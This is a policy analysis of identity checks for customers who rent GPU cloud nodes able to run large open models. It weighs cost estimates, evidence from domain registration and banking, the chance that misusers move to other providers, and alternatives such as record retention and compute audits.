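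An older objection to identity checks is also weaker for GPU nodes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, argued that a criminal could do the same things with a cheap used computer and an open Wi-Fi connection. This is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but a cheap used computer can't run DeepSeek V3 at a useful speed.

### Objections to checks, with replies

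Companies that collect customers' identities create a target for hackers and government demands, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*. This risk is real, since SemiAnalysis' testers found several GPU clouds exposing information about their customers. But Commerce would have required providers to keep only a description of the identity document they relied on, not a copy. A specialist company could also do the check and tell the provider whether the customer passed, although the specialist would then become a target. The check doesn't reveal what a customer asks the model.

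The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, says in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that US law restricts what cloud companies can tell the government about their customers, and that Europe would probably object as well. This objection applies most clearly to the reports on AI training, which would have named the customer. For the identity checks, providers would have kept the records themselves and reported how often they failed to verify someone or refused an account.

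**Cost.** Estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one new account | Commerce | $39, for 20 minutes of work |
| Designing a provider's identification program | Commerce | $9,440, once |
| All affected US providers, per year | Commerce | $270,672 to $171.7 million |
| Building the system at a smaller company | A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition | More than $1 million and at least a year of engineering |
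| Reviewing one bank customer | A 2022 survey of banks, cited by the Coalition | $500 to $4,500 |

Commerce's estimate of $39 per new account leaves out most of the overhead. Adding its estimates for updating the program and certifying it each year brings the cost to about $105 per new account for a provider with 100 new accounts a year, or $82 for one with 1,000. Even $39 is more than the price of an hour on eight H200s, and would add 13% to the $296 bill for the eight-hour session described earlier, but only once per customer.

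The bank figures are probably much too high for checking someone who rents a single server, because the reviews in that survey took between 31 and 210 days, far longer than a passport check. The $1 million estimate comes from a company that would have had to pay the cost, but it shows why a provider's size matters. Spread over ten years, $1 million adds $100 to the cost of each new account for a provider that gains 1,000 customers a year, and $1,000 for one that gains 100. Vast.ai has more than 120,000 customers, so the same system would cost it about $8 per customer.

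Commerce considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because attackers could use an exempt company to reach the wider network. Its proposal allowed a provider to reduce the burden by adopting another company's identification program, and a shared checking service would spread the engineering cost.

The Digital Chamber (2024), a blockchain trade association, says that small decentralised providers may have neither direct contact with customers nor the resources to check them. Hosts on Vast.ai are in a similar position, but the marketplace could check customers for all of them.

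Identity checks could exclude legitimate users who don't have a document that a provider accepts, or who live under a government that might punish them for their work. ITIF adds that providers would have to check documents from many countries and in many languages, which could delay new customers. Researchers on short projects could lose days. Commerce's proposal allowed evidence other than documents, so a provider could accept confirmation from a university or employer. That would help someone at a large institution more than an independent researcher.

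Nearly everyone who is checked is harmless. Suppose that a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of whom plan serious harm, and that checks stop half of those ten. At $39 each, the checks cost $3.9 million, or $780,000 per person stopped. If the provider also wrongly refuses 1% of its customers, it turns away about 1,000 legitimate users to stop five harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and no one has published the real share of harmful renters. Spending $780,000 to stop one spammer would be far too much, but it could be worthwhile to prevent an attack on a hospital network.

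### What other industries have measured

The most relevant numbers come from domain names, which criminals register in bulk for phishing sites. *INFERMAL* (2025), a statistical comparison of companies that sell domain names, linked strict restrictions on registration to 63% less abuse. According to a summary published by Domain Name Wire (2025), these restrictions included registration delays as well as identity verification, so the 63% isn't the effect of identity checks alone.

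The same study linked each dollar of discount to 49% more malicious registrations. If criminals are that sensitive to price, the cost of an eight-GPU node may already keep many of them away, leaving less misuse for an identity check to prevent. The comparison has limits because a phishing gang needs many cheap domains, while someone misusing a large model might need only one node for a day.

Banks have followed KYC rules for decades, but the effect of those rules on crime is hard to measure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the money laundered through the financial system. This suggests that the rules rarely lead to seizures, but the estimate doesn't measure how many criminals they deterred.

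The evidence is better on whether companies carry out the checks. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. A rule for GPU providers could therefore achieve little unless someone tested whether they followed it.

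Banking is also an imperfect model for cloud services. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC, 2023) points out that banks can see what is in a transaction, while infrastructure companies usually can't see their customers' content. A bank can therefore link suspicious payments to a customer's identity, whereas a GPU provider that knew who its customers were would still see much less activity that might look suspicious.

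Official advice on identity checks is divided. In a passage quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, NSTAC concluded that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of US infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the committee's work when it urged the government to revise or withdraw the order behind the proposal. Two years later, CISA and its partners recommended that internet providers collect and verify customers' identities, including proof of identity and bank details. Their goal was narrower than NSTAC's, since they wanted to stop criminal hosting companies from leasing capacity. Neither recommendation included a measurement of how checks affect abuse.

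### Whether misusers would go elsewhere

If only some providers introduced checks, some misusers would probably move to others, but not all of the alternatives are equally good for them.

Hundreds of companies rent out GPUs, so a customer who objects to a check can try many others, including foreign providers that Commerce's rule would not have covered. NSTAC found that getting information through foreign governments often takes longer than the attack itself, so a move abroad could make investigations harder. But the United States could require any foreign provider that wants US chips to check its customers, as it already does for some providers in China. Switching providers is also harder during a GPU shortage like the one in spring 2026.

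The domain-name study can't show how much misuse would move elsewhere, because it compared abuse between registrars. The 63% could include criminals who chose a laxer registrar instead of giving up. CircleID's *Cybercriminals are driving significant domain name market demand* reports that five registrars accounted for half of the domains created in 2025 that later appeared on blocklists. This is consistent with criminals seeking out convenient sellers, but some registrars are also much larger than others.

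A server with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. At November's median rent, $300,000 pays for more than 8,000 hours on one, so buying makes little sense for a short project. A state agency or a rich criminal group could afford it. Most others would have to run a smaller or heavily compressed model on a cheaper machine, which might still be good enough for their purpose.

The easiest substitute for renting a node is to buy hosted access to a full-size open model by the token, but an operator then runs the model. Some operators look for misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025, and others may not. If checks on rented nodes pushed misusers towards operators that monitor their services, the checks could do some good even if nobody gave up.

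Capable groups could probably continue despite the checks, but people with less money or patience might give up or accept a weaker model, so the claim that checks would "only" move users is too strong. The size of each group is unknown.

### Comparing the policy options

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing and rated each on a four-point scale. The ratings concern whether a measure can be built, not whether it would reduce crime. KYC checks received the second-highest rating, "near-term", which means they need engineering work but no new research. Individual providers could run them easily, but a customer can split their use among several providers or countries. The billing and usage records that providers already keep received the top rating, "currently deployable".

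*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing how much computing each cloud customer receives. A provider would multiply the chips' peak speed by the share of it in use, the number of chips and the number of seconds, then check the total against its bills and report the results twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness, based on their own judgement rather than a test. They suggest auditing only customers who exceed a set number of GPU-hours per quarter, but acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses may not need unusually large amounts of computing. An eight-hour session on an eight-GPU node uses 64 GPU-hours. If the limit were 1,000 GPU-hours per quarter, a renter could use the node for more than five days before the audits covered them.

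The table compares five options for someone who rents one node.

| Option | What the renter would experience | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for everyone | Proof of identity before the first rental | Covers short rentals and leaves no gap for small customers | Highest cost and loss of privacy, mostly for harmless users |
| Checks above a limit | A check only for a large enough rental or bill | Spares most small customers | Misses harmful use below the limit |
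| Shared records among providers | Possible refusal because of conduct elsewhere | Can reveal use divided among several companies | Mistakes follow a customer from one provider to another |
| Record-keeping without prior verification | No delay, but the provider keeps details for a fixed period | Helps investigators at low cost | The customer may have given a false name |
| No new duty | No change | No added cost or data collection | Relies on payment records and each provider's own checks |

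The type of limit determines which renters are checked and when. With a limit of $1,000 a month, someone renting eight H200s would be checked only after 27 hours, probably too late to prevent brief misuse. A limit based on hardware would apply from the first minute. If it covered any server with at least 640 GB of GPU memory, it would include every eight-GPU data-centre node in the earlier memory table but not people who rent a single GPU. It would also leave out misuse of models as small as the one LameHug used.

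Companies could share some records without creating a common database of all customers. NSTAC suggested that they work together to identify fraudulent accounts, which could make attacks considerably more expensive. Avellar and Grunewald point to the US system that lets banks exchange information about suspected money laundering. The law protects banks that make such reports, but NSTAC noted that this protection doesn't cover technology companies. Customers would also need a way to correct errors, since a false fraud report could otherwise shut them out of the market.

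The Institute for Security and Technology wanted the proposal's exemption for providers with a good abuse-deterrence program to become the norm, with groups of providers running programs together. Under such a program, providers could look for stolen accounts and respond quickly to complaints without checking every customer's passport. They would still have trouble detecting a model that someone was using privately on a single node.

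On the available evidence, keeping records for longer is the easiest new duty to justify for single-node rentals. Providers already hold much of the information, and longer retention addresses the problem of accounts that disappear before an investigation begins. Checking identities before the rental could prevent more harm, but it costs much more, and justifying that cost depends on a deterrent effect that nobody has measured for GPU rentals.

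Governments could measure whether checking small customers reduces misuse. A group of providers could introduce checks in stages, starting with eight-GPU nodes, and compare confirmed abuse before and after. They would also need to count abandoned sign-ups and wrongly refused customers, and to track abuse at providers without checks to see how much had moved there. Serious misuse of large models may be too rare for such a trial to detect a change, but stolen payment cards and hijacked accounts are more common, so a change in those would show up sooner.
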